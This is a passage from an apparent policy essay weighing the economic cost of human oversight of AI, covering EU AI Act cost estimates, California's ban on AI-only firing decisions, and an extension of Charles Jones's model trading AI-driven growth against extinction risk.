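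When it proposed the Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that human oversight would cost a business using a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At the $47 an hour that GDPval's reviewers cost, this would pay for between two and four hours a week. That is enough time to monitor a system and look into complaints, but only enough for 70 to 110 full reviews a year at 109 minutes each. The Commission evidently did not expect anyone to repeat the system's work. Its estimate also predates AI agents, which produce far more for a person to check. Narayanan and Kapoor mention credible concerns that the Act's requirements are already heavy enough to create a "runaway bureaucracy".

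California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies to a rare and serious decision. A company with 1,000 employees that dismisses 50 of them a year and spends two hours reviewing each case would use 100 of the roughly two million hours its employees work. Even if each review took ten times as long, the economic loss would be negligible. Laws like this can keep a person involved in the decisions where mistakes do the most harm, but they cover too little work to do much to preserve supervision across the economy.

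A law can more easily require a human reviewer than ensure that the reviewer pays attention. A manager who approves fifty dismissals in ten minutes might satisfy a badly written rule. Liability for errors avoids this problem, but it works only if the victim can discover the error and prove its source. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, is sceptical of any attempt to steer AI by policy, because AI's effects on jobs depend on millions of separate business decisions. That objection is fair for plans covering the whole labour market but weaker for a rule about a single type of decision.

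### Weighing growth against catastrophe

Some advocates of supervision would accept lower output in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this trade in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simple version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of human extinction, and society decides how long to run it. It should stop when

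value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 for the United States today, meaning that a year of life is worth six times what an average person consumes in a year. The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10, so running AI is worth the risk at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, and the left-hand side rises towards 10. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people. Under one common assumption, society runs AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another, it stops after four or five years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should never start, because the right-hand side would be 5, already below 6.

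The model has no human supervisors, but it is easy to add a safer option that grows more slowly. The comparison then depends on the extra growth and extra risk from dropping supervision. The next table is an original extension of Jones's formula. It keeps his 10% growth and value of 6, and assumes that supervision lowers the risk, which is a separate question.

| Share of AI's growth available under supervision | Extra growth from dropping it | Highest extra yearly risk worth accepting |
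|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5 points | 0.8% |
| 80% | 2 points | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 0.08% |

So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about supervision because one thinks it would reduce the growth by half and the other by a twentieth. The table shows shares of a growth rate, and these can be much lower than the share of hours saved on a fixed set of tasks.

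Jones also finds that society should accept far more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Barnett and his co-authors count medical cures among the main reasons to hurry, and Aguirre concedes that slower medical progress is "a real cost" of his proposal. The loss depends on how much sooner unsupervised AI would find the cures. It could be considerable if research is short of ideas and people to test them, but small if, as in the ten-year drug project, most of the time goes on trials that take just as long whether or not people check the AI's work.
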